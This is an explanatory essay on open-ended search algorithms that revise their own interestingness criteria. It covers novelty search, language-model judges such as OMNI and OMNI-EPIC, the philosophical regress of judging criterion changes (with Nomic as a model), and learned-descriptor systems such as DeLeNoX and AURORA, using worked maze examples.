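# Open-ended AI systems that revise their own criteria of interestingness

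## Open-ended search and the criteria that steer it

Open-ended search is a process meant to keep producing new and interesting things without a fixed end goal. The usual model for it is biological evolution, but human science and culture also serve as models. Computer scientists study it mainly in artificial life research and in evolutionary computation, which breeds programs or designs by repeated variation and selection. An ordinary optimiser measures how close each attempt comes to a target. An open-ended search has no such target, but it cannot keep everything it produces, so it needs a rule, called an interestingness criterion, for deciding which products are worth keeping or pursuing. Some recent systems can change this criterion while they run.

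### The loop

The older system is novelty search. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested it on a simulated robot that has to drive through a maze to a goal within a time limit. Some of the maze's dead ends run close to the goal. A search that scores robots by their final distance from the goal tends to breed robots that drive into one of these dead ends and stay there, because the way out at first leads away from the goal. Lehman and Stanley call such an objective deceptive. Novelty search ignores the goal and rewards a robot for stopping where earlier robots did not.

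The search runs in a loop. It generates a candidate by slightly changing the neural network that steered an earlier robot. It lets the new robot drive and describes the run by a few measured features, here the two coordinates of the point where the robot stopped. The search compares products by these features, which make up the descriptor space. The judge then scores the robot by applying the interestingness criterion. In novelty search the judge is a formula, but it can also be a program or a language model. If the score clears a threshold, the robot enters the archive, the stored collection of earlier products from which the search continues. The search then picks high scorers as parents and starts again.

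The maze experiment has no task generator, the part of later systems that proposes the next problem or environment to work on. Instead, the researchers drew two mazes themselves.

Novelty search took significantly fewer trials to find robots that reached the goal than a search that aimed for it. In a second experiment, two-legged robots learned to walk. Over 50 runs, the robots bred by novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for robots bred for distance. The best robot from novelty search walked 13.7 metres, and the best one bred for distance walked 6.8 metres.

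### The novelty score

The formula measures how empty the neighbourhood of a candidate is. In the notation of *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020), lightly simplified:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(φ(x), φ(v₁)) + … + dist(φ(x), φ(vₖ))]

Here x is the candidate, φ(x) is its descriptor, and v₁ to vₖ are the k earlier products whose descriptors lie nearest to it. The score is the mean distance to those neighbours. (Full versions also look for neighbours in the current population. The example below uses the archive alone.)

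In an invented maze ten metres square, k = 2, the entry threshold is 3, and the archive holds three robots that stopped at (2, 2), (2, 6) and (5, 2). Robot P stops at (5, 6), which is 5, 3 and 4 metres from the archived stopping places, so its score is (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5. Robot Q stops at (2, 3), which is 1, 3 and about 3.2 metres from them, so its score is (1 + 3)/2 = 2. The search archives P and discards Q.

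Each run could instead be described by the number of metres driven. The archived robots might have driven 4, 8 and 7 metres, P 9, and Q 20, most of it in circles. P's two nearest neighbours would then be 1 and 2 metres away, and Q's would be 12 and 13.

| Robot | Stopping place | Metres driven | Novelty by stopping place | Novelty by metres driven |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | (5, 6) | 9 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
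| Q | (2, 3) | 20 | 2 | 12.5 |

Both columns use the same robots, formula and threshold, but the winner changes. The difference compounds because the next generation descends from the winner and is scored against an archive that includes that winner.

Lehman and Stanley concede that the novelty measure, like a fitness function, has to fit the domain. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) reports that an excessively detailed descriptor can lead the search into regions unrelated to the task. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) reports the same weakness for very large descriptor spaces and addresses it by restoring an ordinary fitness objective alongside novelty.

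### The hidden-objective objection

If so much depends on the descriptor, the search may have a goal after all. Someone chose the descriptor, the distance, the formula and the threshold before the run began, and together these determine what the search selects for. On this view the loop has a hidden objective, a goal that no one states but that is built into the fixed parts of the system. In the maze, that objective is to spread stopping places evenly over the floor. The swarm robotics work describes novelty search in much the same way, as aiming to explore the behaviour space uniformly. *Agent Spaces* (2021), a theoretical treatment of learning algorithms, takes the objection further and argues that because a human supplies the behaviour function, the exploration, the diversity and the final reward all rest on the practitioner's beliefs.

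In their walking experiment, Lehman and Stanley described each robot by the position of its centre of mass, sampled once a second. The score did not reward walking well, but a robot could only count as new if its body got to a different place or got there at a different time. A descriptor built from knee angles might well have produced many robots that fell over in different ways.

On Lehman and Stanley's account, nobody knows in advance how to reach an empty region of the descriptor space, so the search cannot aim for one and can only follow whatever is new at the moment. Others add that the objective of an open-ended search keeps changing, which sets it apart from optimisation. *Toward Modeling Creative Processes for Algorithmic Painting* (2022) reports that argument and rejects it. The essay notes that novelty search, when applied to path planning, is essentially a variant of a classic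 goal-directed planning algorithm. It also argues that human innovators who appear to have no goal usually have a very high-level one. Elvis Presley and his band, for example, made unplanned discoveries while trying to record a good song.

Much of this dispute is about what "objective" means. Novelty search has no objective in the sense of a described end state, such as a robot standing at the exit, and the experiments show that leaving one out makes a practical difference. It does have an objective in the broader sense of any quantity that the process maximises, and Lehman and Stanley themselves write that it explicitly maximises novelty. The growing archive changes which robots score well, but not the formula or the descriptor, which are the parts that a system revising its own criterion would have to edit.

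The hidden objective may also differ from what the designers want. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), by Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman, distinguishes the experimenter's ideal objective from the explicit incentive that drives the search. In directed search the incentive is nearly always a direct translation of the ideal, while in open-ended search it is often a guess about which creative forces will lead to the ideal. For instance, a researcher who hopes to obtain intelligence by imitating evolution rewards survival and reproduction. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman regard this indirectness as a safety problem because it makes the outcome harder to control.

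Some researchers accept that a subjective choice remains and try to identify it exactly. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024) searches for simulations that keep producing images unlike all their earlier ones. It measures the difference in the internal representation of a vision-language model, which stands in for a human observer. According to the paper, the subjective choice then becomes which representation to use.

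Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give a general definition of open-endedness that depends on an observer. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting product number T after seeing the first t products. The system is novel if, for any fixed t and any later T, there is a still later T′ with a larger expected error. It is learnable if the expected error on any given product falls as t grows. A system that meets both conditions is open-ended for that observer. A television showing static stops being novel once the viewer has learned the distribution of the noise, and if it keeps switching to arbitrary new distributions, it is not learnable. Interestingness enters the definition through the observer's choice of ℓ, which determines which features of a product are worth predicting, rather than as a separate term.

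### A language model as judge

A designer still has to replace the judge with something, and Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, argue against writing another formula. Their reason is Goodhart's law, which they quote in Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A measure is useful because, among ordinary candidates, a high score tends to go with the quality people care about. But a search breeds from the top scorers, so it drifts towards unusual candidates whose high scores no longer indicate that quality. If the descriptor is metres driven, for example, each robot that circles a few metres further than its predecessors counts as new, and the archive fills with circling robots. Zhang and colleagues hold that people recognise interesting things without being able to define them, and that language models have absorbed this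 ability from human writing about what is interesting or dull.

OMNI (Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness) uses this judge to help choose which tasks an agent in a simulated world practises next. A first filter favours tasks with high learning progress, meaning that the agent's success rate on them has recently changed. This screens out tasks that are too hard or already mastered, but leaves many trivial variants, such as laying out silverware in slightly new arrangements. OMNI therefore also prompts a language model with a description of the environment, the tasks the agent already does well, and the candidates to assess. It multiplies the sampling weight of every task the model labels boring by 0.001, so the agent practises an interesting task about a thousand times as often as a boring one with equal learning progress.

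The main test used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Zhang and colleagues mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones, mostly of the form "collect N wood", and 1,023 impossible ones. They counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time. With tasks drawn at random, the agent learned 4, including 3 of the interesting ones. It learned 55 with learning progress alone, including 9 interesting ones, and 82 with OMNI, including 14 interesting ones. In BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks, it learned 1, 4 and 8 tasks with the same three methods.

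These gains are clear, but the experiments tested a narrower question than the one OMNI is meant to answer. The researchers had decided beforehand which Crafter tasks were boring, and the language model had to reproduce their labels. It did so almost as well as an oracle built for comparison, and it also managed when the boring tasks were compounds or synonyms of the interesting ones. GPT-3 and GPT-4, the models tested, could evidently recognise redundant tasks. The tests provide little evidence on the harder question of whether the models could tell which of two quite different unexplored tasks deserves the effort.

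*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) combines the same kind of judge with a task generator in a full loop. One language model reads a few similar tasks from the archive, both solved and failed, and proposes a new one in plain words. Another turns the proposal into Python code that specifies the simulated world, the reward and the conditions for ending an attempt. A further model call compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and rejects it if it adds nothing interesting. Otherwise, an agent trains on the task, generated code checks for success, and the task joins the archive as solved or failed. In one run, after agents had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, the generator proposed a bridge with both, which an agent also learned to cross.

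Versions without the archive or without the interestingness judge did worse on two measures: the spread of tasks across a map built from text embeddings, and the number of tasks that were solvable, solved and judged interesting by a language model. The second measure favors a system that already filters its tasks through a language model. The spread of tasks is better evidence, though it comes from three repetitions without any agent training, and the embedding is itself another hand-chosen descriptor.

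### Why let the criterion change

In both systems, the judge's instructions and weights stay fixed, though its answers change as the list of past tasks in its prompt grows. Zhang and colleagues do not expect a fixed judge to be good enough forever. They point out that, by Goodhart's law, if designers trained a task generator to get the judge's approval, that approval might stop being a good sign of interestingness. They propose retraining the judge on new human feedback as often as necessary, so people would revise the criterion. Herrmann and Schmidhuber set a stricter standard in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, where a truly open-ended cycle must be fully autonomous and cannot depend on humans to filter its products.

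A fixed criterion can also stop finding anything new to reward, even if nobody games it. The floor of the ten-metre maze can be divided into 25 squares with two-metre sides. Any two points in a square are less than 3 metres apart, so once a square holds two archived stopping places, a third robot that stops there must score below the threshold of 3. The archive can therefore never hold more than 50 stopping places. A lower threshold would let in more, but only by counting ever finer differences in position, which Lehman and Stanley admit a human observer would find underwhelming. Herrmann and Schmidhuber make the general point that a system rewarded for coverage approaches even coverage and then stops learning.

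The criteria also reflect their makers' assumptions. A hand-designed descriptor space requires prior knowledge of the system and the task, as *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021) points out, and anything its designers left out cannot count as new. Some systems therefore learn the descriptor from data. A language model brings in the assumptions of the people who wrote its training text, and Faldor and colleagues leave open how well its judgments of interestingness apply to discoveries unlike anything in that text.

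Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, however, requires the observer to fix the loss ℓ in advance, without any knowledge of the system. Otherwise the observer could discard the system's products, construct others that the observer finds novel and learnable, and call the system open-ended because of those. A system that revises its own criterion loses this safeguard unless something else, inside or outside the system, stays fixed enough to judge the revision by.

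## Why a revised criterion needs something to judge the revision

In the invented maze, the search kept robot P when it compared stopping places, and it would have kept robot Q if it had compared metres driven. If the search can make this switch itself, it needs a standard for judging whether metres driven is the better descriptor. If it can also revise that standard, it needs another one to judge the revision. This is the criterion regress, in which each change of criterion needs a further criterion to judge it. The regress extends the hidden-objective objection to systems that revise themselves, because wherever the chain of criteria stops, the last one may be fixed.

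### What a system can change

Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, supplies a notation for the problem. At any time t a system has functional rules, Φ(t), which shape what it does. It has mechanisms, M(t), which can change those rules, and evaluation criteria, N(t), by which it selects or judges a change. When a neural network learns, for instance, its weights are the rules, the optimiser is the mechanism and the loss function is the criterion. In lightly simplified form, a rule R changes like this:

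R(t+1) = M(R(t), N(t), W(t))

Here W(t) is the state of the environment. The criterion N(t) helps to determine the new rule but does not itself change.

Koch sorts self-modification into four regimes according to the deepest part that changes. The right-hand column applies the scheme to the maze.

| Regime | What changes | Example from the maze |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed | No rule, mechanism or criterion | A robot drives with a finished network |
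| Local | A low-level rule | The search alters the network's weights |
| Structural | A control rule or a mechanism | The search alters the size of its own mutations |
| Evaluative | A criterion: N(t) becomes N(t+1) | The search replaces stopping place with metres driven |

A change in any of these regimes can be blind, meaning that the system's representation of the change, if it has one, plays no part in causing it. A system could therefore revise its criterion without representing the revision at all.

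Whether a change counts as *self*-modification depends on what one counts as part of the system. If people retrain OMNI's language-model judge on new feedback, it is they who change its criterion, not the judge. In Koch's view, counting those people as part of the system only changes which system is being discussed, because it gives the original judge no new ability. Koch therefore classes training on human feedback as modification from outside, and lists no uncontroversial current AI example of the evaluative regime.

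Zong, Liu and colleagues (2026) come to a similar estimate in *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems*, a survey of AI agents that adapt alongside each other and their environments. They write Ω for the mechanism that drives this adaptation, which covers what evolves, when, where and how, and how the system evaluates the result. In the most advanced stage of their scheme, the system revises Ω through a process Γ of its own. They concede that little current work qualifies. Their requirement is also weaker than Koch's in one respect, since a system could revise Ω by changing only the timing of its adaptation, without changing how it evaluates the result.

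### The argument, premise by premise

The regress argument can run as follows:

1. A system revises its criterion by selection: it adopts some proposed criteria and rejects others.
2. To select, it has to apply a standard to the proposals.
3. The standard stays the same while the system applies it.
4. The standard is the current criterion, the proposed criterion or some further one.
5. If the system can revise that standard as well, premises 1 to 4 apply to the new revision.
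6. Whatever ends the chain of standards, or keeps it going, is an objective that the whole process maximises.

The first five premises produce the regress. Only with the sixth does the argument reach a hidden objective.

Premise 1 is too broad, because criteria also change without selection. Koch describes three ways a criterion can evolve. Contact with the environment can shift it without any explicit decision. An agent can also commit to an experience that will change its preferences in ways it cannot predict well, a case Koch takes from the philosopher L. A. Paul. Such an agent selects the experience, but hardly the resulting preferences. Finally, an artificial system can test a change on a copy of itself and assess the result by its earlier standards. Koch holds that in all three cases there is still some evaluative context from which the agent undertakes the change or someone judges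 it. This is plainly true of the test on a copy. The claim is weaker for a criterion that drifts under outside influence, since the judging may come only afterwards and from someone else. Premise 1 holds for deliberate revision, which is what the designers of self-revising systems want.

Premise 2 must be similarly limited to selection that depends on what the proposals are like, because selecting by coin toss requires no standard.

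Premise 3 is Koch's principle of local evaluative closure, which requires only that a search keep its measure fixed while it compares two things. The maze shows why this is hard to deny. Under either descriptor, exactly one of the two robots, P or Q, enters the archive. If the search changed descriptors between scoring P and scoring Q, both might enter, or neither, and the result would not follow from any criterion. The criterion that stays fixed during one comparison may be what changes in the next.

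Premise 4 is complicated by the fact that the novelty formula scores robots, not descriptors. To judge a descriptor by the formula, the system needs a bridging rule. For example, it could breed some robots under each descriptor, then compare the robots by the current descriptor. Suppose that breeding under stopping place produces robots P, and breeding under metres driven produces robots Q. Judged by stopping place, P score higher and the system rejects the switch to metres driven. Judged by metres driven, Q score higher and the system adopts the switch. The decisions differ, even though the robots are the same, because each descriptor gives higher scores to the robots bred under it.

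Koch calls this difficulty the evaluative lock. If the system uses its old criterion, N(t), to approve the change to N(t+1), then in that sense the old criterion still governs. If the system uses another criterion, someone has to specify which one and how it relates to N(t). Koch's framework identifies this problem but does not solve it. Formal work on self-modifying agents has tried to derive the consequences of each choice.

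### Improvers and judges

Premise 5 looks like an older puzzle, the mechanism regress, in which every improver needs a further improver to improve it. That regress has a good answer, but the same answer may not work for criteria.

In passages collected in *Lecture 6 Quotes*, a university course handout, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter writes that when people think, they change their mental rules, and also the rules that change those rules. But these are all "software rules", and the neurons underneath keep working in the same way. He compares the mind to Escher's lithograph of two hands that seem to draw each other. Escher drew both hands, and neither can reach him. Similarly, when a computer program edits its own code, the interpreter that runs it is a single program that stays the same, and the edits are changes to its data.

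For Hofstadter, this also answers the worry that a machine would need rules for applying its rules, rules for applying those, and so on. The lowest rules are part of the hardware and "run without permission". So an improver that can edit itself needs no second improver above it, which is what "Hyperagents" claims about its own system.

But an interpreter will run a program whether the program rewards stopping places or metres driven. The program cannot change the interpreter, but the interpreter does not rank one criterion above the other. Hofstadter's bottom level therefore ends the chain of mechanisms, but each criterion still needs something to judge it.

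Hofstadter comes closer to discussing criteria in his reply to the computer scientist Arthur Samuel. In what Hofstadter admits is a caricature, Samuel argued that no computer wants anything, because somebody else programmed it, and that only a machine that programmed itself from nothing would have desires of its own. Hofstadter answers that people didn't program themselves either. He argues that their desires arise from the physical organisation of their brains, and that a machine's desires could arise from its organisation in much the same way.

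This convincingly explains where a criterion comes from. A criterion can have a cause that is not itself a criterion, so the chain of earlier criteria need not go back forever. But the explanation does not show whether a new criterion is better than the one it replaced. Brain chemistry might explain why a critic came to love a kind of painting she used to find dull, but the explanation would be the same whether her judgement had improved or worsened.

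### Where a chain of judges can end

A chain of judges can end in a fixed last criterion, turn back on itself in a loop, or go on without end.

If a designer builds the chain as a stack of searches, the last criterion is fixed. *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems* (Wiggins, 2006) formalises the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between exploratory creativity, which finds new things inside a conceptual space such as a musical style, and transformational creativity, which changes the rules that define the space. The framework starts from a universe U of all possible concepts. Rules R pick out the part of U that belongs to the space, rules T direct the search through it, and rules E assign value to what the search finds. Two composers can therefore share a style (the same R) but work in different ways (different T), and whether a piece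 is a fugue (R) is a separate question from whether it is a good one (E).

These rules are themselves expressions in a formal language, so a second search can look for sets of rules, which makes transformation a search at a higher level. Wiggins mostly leaves the question of value for another time, but the higher search also needs rules of value to tell a promising set of rules from a useless one, and revising those takes a search higher still. Anyone who builds such a system has to stop adding levels somewhere, and nothing then evaluates the value rule at the top. If that rule ranks all the changes below it, the hidden-objective objection is correct for this system. If it is only a loose filter that passes any set of rules that generates anything at all, the objection is much weaker, because a great many different criteria pass.

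The game Nomic, which the philosopher Peter Suber invented in 1982, is a working model of the loop. *A Game of Self-Amendment* describes it as a game in which changing the rules is a move. Suber's essay *Nomic* lists 29 starting rules, of which 16 are called "immutable" and 13 "mutable", but players can change even an immutable rule by voting to make it mutable and then amending it like any other. They can also repeal Rule 101, which requires players to obey the rules. A German philosopher wrote to Suber that this rule should stand outside the game and be truly unchangeable. Suber replied that he had included it so that players could amend it, and that if they did, they would deserve what they got. He writes that Nomic has no "inviolate level", whereas Hofstadter says every self-modifying system must have almost exactly that.

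Suppose that the players want to relax Rule 109, under which only a unanimous vote can make an immutable rule mutable. Rule 109 is immutable too, so it governs its own demotion:

1. A player proposes to make Rule 109 mutable. Under Rule 109, everyone has to agree.
2. A player proposes that a simple majority should be enough in future. Rule 109 is now mutable, so the ordinary amendment vote decides.
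3. From then on, a majority can expose any of the remaining immutable rules to amendment.

Under Rule 107, a change takes effect only after the vote that adopts it is complete, and it never applies retroactively. The players therefore always vote under the rules as they stood before the vote, which is Koch's local closure written as a game rule.

Some legal theorists have doubted that such a step is coherent. Alf Ross argued that a constitution's amendment clause contradicts itself when people use it to amend that same clause. In *The Paradox of Self-Amendment*, Suber (1990) agrees that this is a contradiction but denies that it makes the amendment unlawful, because legal systems regularly amend their amendment clauses and courts accept the results. He argues that if every valid change of law needed the authority of an earlier and higher rule, any lawful regime would need an infinite series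 of predecessors and no new legal system could ever start. In his view, the authority of law ultimately rests on what people accept and do.

Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues (2025) respond to such paradoxes differently. In *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems*, they argue that the apparent contradictions disappear once a model includes time, because time turns the paradox into a process. Organisms and societies change the rules they live by, one state leading to the next. Nomic's Rule 107 puts rule changes in order in the same way, on a small scale. But the order only shows which rule applies at which moment, and gives no reason to prefer the new rule to the old one.

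In Nomic, that reason comes from the players. The written rules set how many votes a proposal needs, but the players decide how to vote according to tastes that no rule records. Because this judgment happens outside the rules, Nomic can leave every rule open to change. Suber gives a similar answer for law, with a society in place of the players. When a program revises its own criterion without voters, something in its code, its weights or its surroundings has to judge the revision.

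A system does worse if it judges a proposed criterion by that same criterion rather than by an earlier one, because it can then adopt almost anything. A criterion that gives every proposal the top score would pass, and so would one that gives the top score only to itself. Passing such a test is therefore not evidence that the criterion is good.

That leaves the chain with no end. No finite machine could hold the whole chain at once, but this is not a problem if the chain is spread over time. The system judges N(1) by N(0), N(2) by N(1), and so on, so it never needs more than one judge at a time. However, nothing has to survive from the first criterion to the hundredth. Koch asks what would then make the two organisations the same system. *Nomic* suggests that a game stays the same game as long as each change follows from properly applying the rules in force, even when none of the starting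 rules remain.

### Several judges in place of a last one

Researchers in computational creativity, the study of programs that make art, music and the like, call this freedom creative autonomy. It requires three things. The system must be able to evaluate a product without asking anyone. It must start and guide changes to its own standards without being told when to change them or when the new ones are acceptable. And neither its evaluations nor its changes may be purely random, although it may try out random adjustments.

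A system doesn't need to be isolated to revise its own standards, and isolation would if anything hinder it. An isolated system's standards may change unpredictably, but the probability of each outcome is fixed before the program starts. A system that learns from one critic is hardly freer, because the critic can keep prodding it until its standards suit the critic. If the system learns from several critics who influence one another, and gives their opinions different weights, no single critic can easily steer it. The highest standard in such a society would emerge from exchanges among its members rather than belong to any one of them.

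In one sketch of how a system might acquire its own standards, the system stores the works it is proudest of and has a built-in need to keep their average rating from falling far. At first it rates everything with tastes borrowed from its critics. When a mentor turns against the kind of work it is proud of, the average drops, and the system adds a standard of its own to hold the rating up. No critic dictated that standard, but the programmer chose the need to protect the average, and the system cannot revise that need. This fixed rule helps determine which standards the system acquires. Because it only sets a floor under the average, many quite different tastes can satisfy it, and it does not push the system towards any one of them.

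### A governing rule without an objective

Premise 6 fails because a governing rule differs from an objective. A governing rule determines which revisions take effect, whereas an objective, in the broad sense that applies to novelty search, is a quantity that the process maximises. Every deliberate revision has a governing rule, so the first five premises hold for deliberate revision, but they do not establish that every revision increases the same quantity.

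The best reply to the regress argument relies on the fact that a system can judge every revision by some criterion without judging them all by the same one. Similarly, everyone has a mother, but people don't all have the same mother. The system may hold a criterion fixed for one step and replace it in the next.

Lehman and Stanley's walking robots show how using a criterion could lead a system to replace it. Robots bred for novelty walked further, on average, than those bred for distance. Suppose a system starts by rewarding distance and adopts any new criterion whose robots do better by the current one. Given the result above, it would switch to novelty because the robots bred for novelty walked further. It would then judge the next proposed criterion by how novel its robots were, and distance would no longer count.

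To extend the example with invented scores, suppose the same system considers switching its criterion from distance to novelty, later from novelty to the number of turns a robot makes, and then from turns back to distance.

| Criterion in force | Proposed replacement | Score of robots bred under the current criterion | Score of robots bred under the replacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance | Novelty | 2 | 4 |
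| Novelty | Turns | 3 | 5 |
| Turns | Distance | 6 | 8 |

Each row uses the scale of the criterion in force. The system approves all three switches and ends with the criterion it started with. No single ranking of the criteria can make every switch a step up, because novelty would have to rank above distance, turns above novelty, and distance above turns, which would put distance above itself. Yet the system followed the same rule at each step, and each switch was an improvement by the criterion in force at the time.

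Anything that follows a rule can be said to maximise its compliance with that rule, so calling compliance with its own approval rule the system's objective excludes no outcome. A stronger argument that the system has an objective would rest on a quantity outside the criteria, such as the size of the archive, which may grow through all three switches. Whether the process selects for that quantity or only produces it as a side effect depends on the system.

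The example shows what is possible, not what real systems do. A small change to the approval rule would bring the objective back. If the system adopted a new criterion only when its robots reached the exit more often, reaching the exit would be the permanent objective, however often the criterion for breeding robots changed. Premise 6 is therefore true of some self-revising systems and false of others, and one has to read a system's approval rule to tell which.

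Random change is a clear test of whether governing implies maximising. Suber suggests that two people who want a larger game of Nomic should add a "robot" player that cannot propose changes but votes by the throw of a die. Suppose that all votes were decided by dice and all proposals were generated at random. The rules would keep changing legally, with a governing rule always in force, but the votes would not depend on what any proposal would do.

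The same set-up works for criteria. Suppose a system has ten to choose from. At each step the generator draws one at random, and a die roll gives it an even chance of being adopted. Over a long run the system spends about a tenth of its time under each criterion. If the generator instead draws "metres driven" four times as often as each of the others, the system spends 4/13 of its time, or about 31 per cent, under that criterion and about 8 per cent under each of the rest. Someone who saw only the record might conclude that the system preferred long drives, but the pattern comes entirely from how often the generator proposes each criterion.

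A random process can even have a predictable end. Suppose that one of the ten criteria, drawn as often as the others, comes with an edit that switches off all further revision. At each step the system has one chance in twenty of adopting it, so on average it does so after twenty steps, and it stays there for good. No standard favoured that outcome. The system stopped there because it was the only place it could not leave. (Suber leaves it to Nomic players to find out whether they can repeal the power to amend completely and irrevocably.)

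Randomness deprives the search of direction only when it decides which revised criteria are approved. Novelty search also varies its robots at random, but it then keeps those that score well, which gives the search a direction. If approval were random but more likely for criteria whose robots reach the exit, the system would again be selecting for reaching the exit, though less reliably.

Random approval thus avoids both the regress and the hidden objective, but it defeats the purpose of revising, since nothing makes the later criteria better than the earlier ones. The open-endedness that Zong and colleagues hope for requires that the mechanism Ω keep changing and that the system's adaptive capability, H, grow without limit. Random approval could meet the first condition indefinitely, but the second requires the system to improve. In their formula, Ω carries a time index and H does not, so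 the same measure of capability has to apply before and after every revision, including revisions that change how the system evaluates itself.

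## Systems that relearn how they measure novelty

A system can revise its criterion without changing the novelty formula by relearning the descriptor φ(x) that the formula compares. It keeps a raw record of each product, such as a picture or a full trajectory, and trains a neural network to reduce each record to a few numbers, which serve as the descriptor until the next round of training.

The network is usually an autoencoder, which has two halves. The encoder f turns a long record x into a short code f(x), and the decoder g tries to rebuild the record from the code. Training adjusts both halves to lower the reconstruction loss, often the mean squared error over the n records:

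L = (1/n) × [‖x₁ − g(f(x₁))‖² + … + ‖xₙ − g(f(xₙ))‖²]

Each term adds up the squared differences between a record and its reconstruction. A short code cannot hold everything in a record, so the loss falls only if the code captures patterns that many records share. The search then uses only the encoder and measures how different two products are by the distance between their codes.

### DeLeNoX: a new encoder for every search

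*Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (Liapis, Martínez and colleagues, 2021; first presented in 2013) describes a system that works by "its own evolving interestingness criterion". DeLeNoX (Deep Learning Novelty Explorer) designs spaceships for arcade games as 49-by-49-pixel pictures. Small neural networks draw the ships, and mutation gradually enlarges the networks, so later ships can have more complicated shapes. Fixed constraints rule out ships that have loose pixels or are too small.

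The experiment ran for six iterations, each with the same steps:

1. A hundred separate novelty searches run for 50 generations, using the current encoder to measure distance. The ten best ships from each make a set of 1,000.
2. A fresh autoencoder trains on this set and learns to compress the left half of each (symmetrical) ship into 64 numbers.
3. The new encoder replaces the old one, and the next searches start with empty archives.

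Training uses the loss to choose among possible encoders. The system then replaces the old encoder with the chosen one because the schedule requires it, without comparing the two. The researchers set the loss, the code length, the novelty formula and the constraints, and the system does not change them.

For comparison, Liapis and colleagues ran six iterations with only the first encoder, which had trained on mostly V-shaped ships and mainly detected diagonal edges. These searches kept producing simple ships, even though their drawing networks had also grown. With retraining, the ships developed curves and later jagged edges. Liapis and colleagues note that the earlier searches could in principle have found these ships, but were very unlikely to.

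The numerical evidence is weaker than the pictures, because the diversity scores come from the system's own encoders. Some later encoders gave high scores to nearly every set of ships, including ships from the run without retraining. Liapis and colleagues take this as a sign that the later features are more general, but an encoder that simply places all its codes further apart would produce the same result.

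The fixed parts of the system also began to cause problems. By the last three iterations, 64 numbers may have been too few to capture the patterns in the ships. Simple shapes reappeared in the sixth iteration, probably because the system had emptied its archives, so old shapes could count as new again. Later researchers nevertheless adapted the method widely, and *Open-Ended Evolution for Minecraft Building Generation* (2022) lists versions for robot behaviours, images and Super Mario levels.

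### AURORA: one encoder, retrained

AURORA (Autonomous Robots that Realise their Abilities), which Antoine Cully introduced in 2019, keeps both its encoder and its archive. It is a quality-diversity algorithm, so it looks for products that differ from one another and score well on a separate measure of performance. Grillotti and Cully (2021), in *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation*, tested it on a maze robot, a six-legged walking robot and a robotic arm that plays air hockey. Each raw record is an overhead picture of 12,288 numbers for the first two robots, and 50 successive positions of the puck for the arm. The encoder reduces each record to ten numbers by default.

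AURORA retrains the encoder on the whole archive at iterations 10, 30, 60, 100, 150 and so on. The intervals widen because the archive changes fastest at the start. Retraining changes every descriptor, so AURORA also recomputes the descriptors of all archived products. Otherwise the search would compare descriptors from two encoders, violating Koch's rule that the measure must not change during a comparison.

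The scale of the distances shifts as well, so a fixed entry threshold would lose its meaning. AURORA corrects the threshold d at each iteration according to the size of the archive:

d ← d × (1 + K × (archive size − target size))

The researchers set the target and the constant K by hand. With a target of 10,000, an archive of 10,500 products and an illustrative K of 0.0001, the threshold rises by 5 per cent. From time to time, AURORA empties the archive and readmits only the products that pass the current threshold. The number of products the researchers want to store therefore partly determines how different a product must be to count as new.

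Grillotti and Cully compared AURORA with a version that used a hand-coded descriptor, the final position of the robot or puck. AURORA reached nearly as many final positions in all three tasks. It also produced kinds of variety that the hand-coded descriptor didn't measure. The walking robot ended up in a wider range of orientations when the code had more than two numbers, and in some runs it learned to roll onto its back. In air hockey, the puck took more varied paths to the same spot, but performance averaged over final positions was lower. *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022), a later study that Cully co-wrote, found only a very small loss of performance compared with a predefined descriptor.

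These results depend on the records that the researchers chose. In each task, one can work out the final position from the picture or the puck's path. Retraining could not have recovered the position from records that lacked this information.

The retraining schedule also affects the results. When Grillotti and Cully made the intervals between trainings grow more than ten times as fast, the walking robot reached significantly fewer positions. They attribute this to how much the archive can change between two trainings, which makes each new encoder disrupt the descriptors. In the maze, where the code had only two numbers, they also trained a new encoder from scratch on the final archive. It arranged the robots more coherently than the encoder trained during the run, even though both used the same loss. AURORA's final descriptor therefore depends on the order of its discoveries.

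### What a reconstruction loss favours

The invented maze shows how the loss determines which descriptor is learned. Suppose each robot's record contains the two coordinates of its stopping place and the metres it drove, but the code can hold only one of these three numbers. The decoder replaces the other two with their averages, so the loss is the sum of their variances. (A real encoder could also blend the measurements.) The archive starts with the original three robots. Lowering the entry threshold then admits P, which drove 9 metres, and Q, which drove 20, mostly in circles.

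| Measurement in the code | Loss with three robots | Loss with P and Q added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First coordinate | 6.4 | 33.2 |
| Second coordinate | 4.9 | 32.0 |
| Metres driven | 5.6 | 5.5 |

At first the encoder does best by keeping the second coordinate. After P and Q arrive, it does best by keeping the distance driven, in metres, and from then on the search rewards robots for driving unusual distances. The criterion has changed largely because one robot drove in circles. If the records gave the distance in kilometres, the variance of the distance would be a million times smaller and the encoder would keep the second coordinate.

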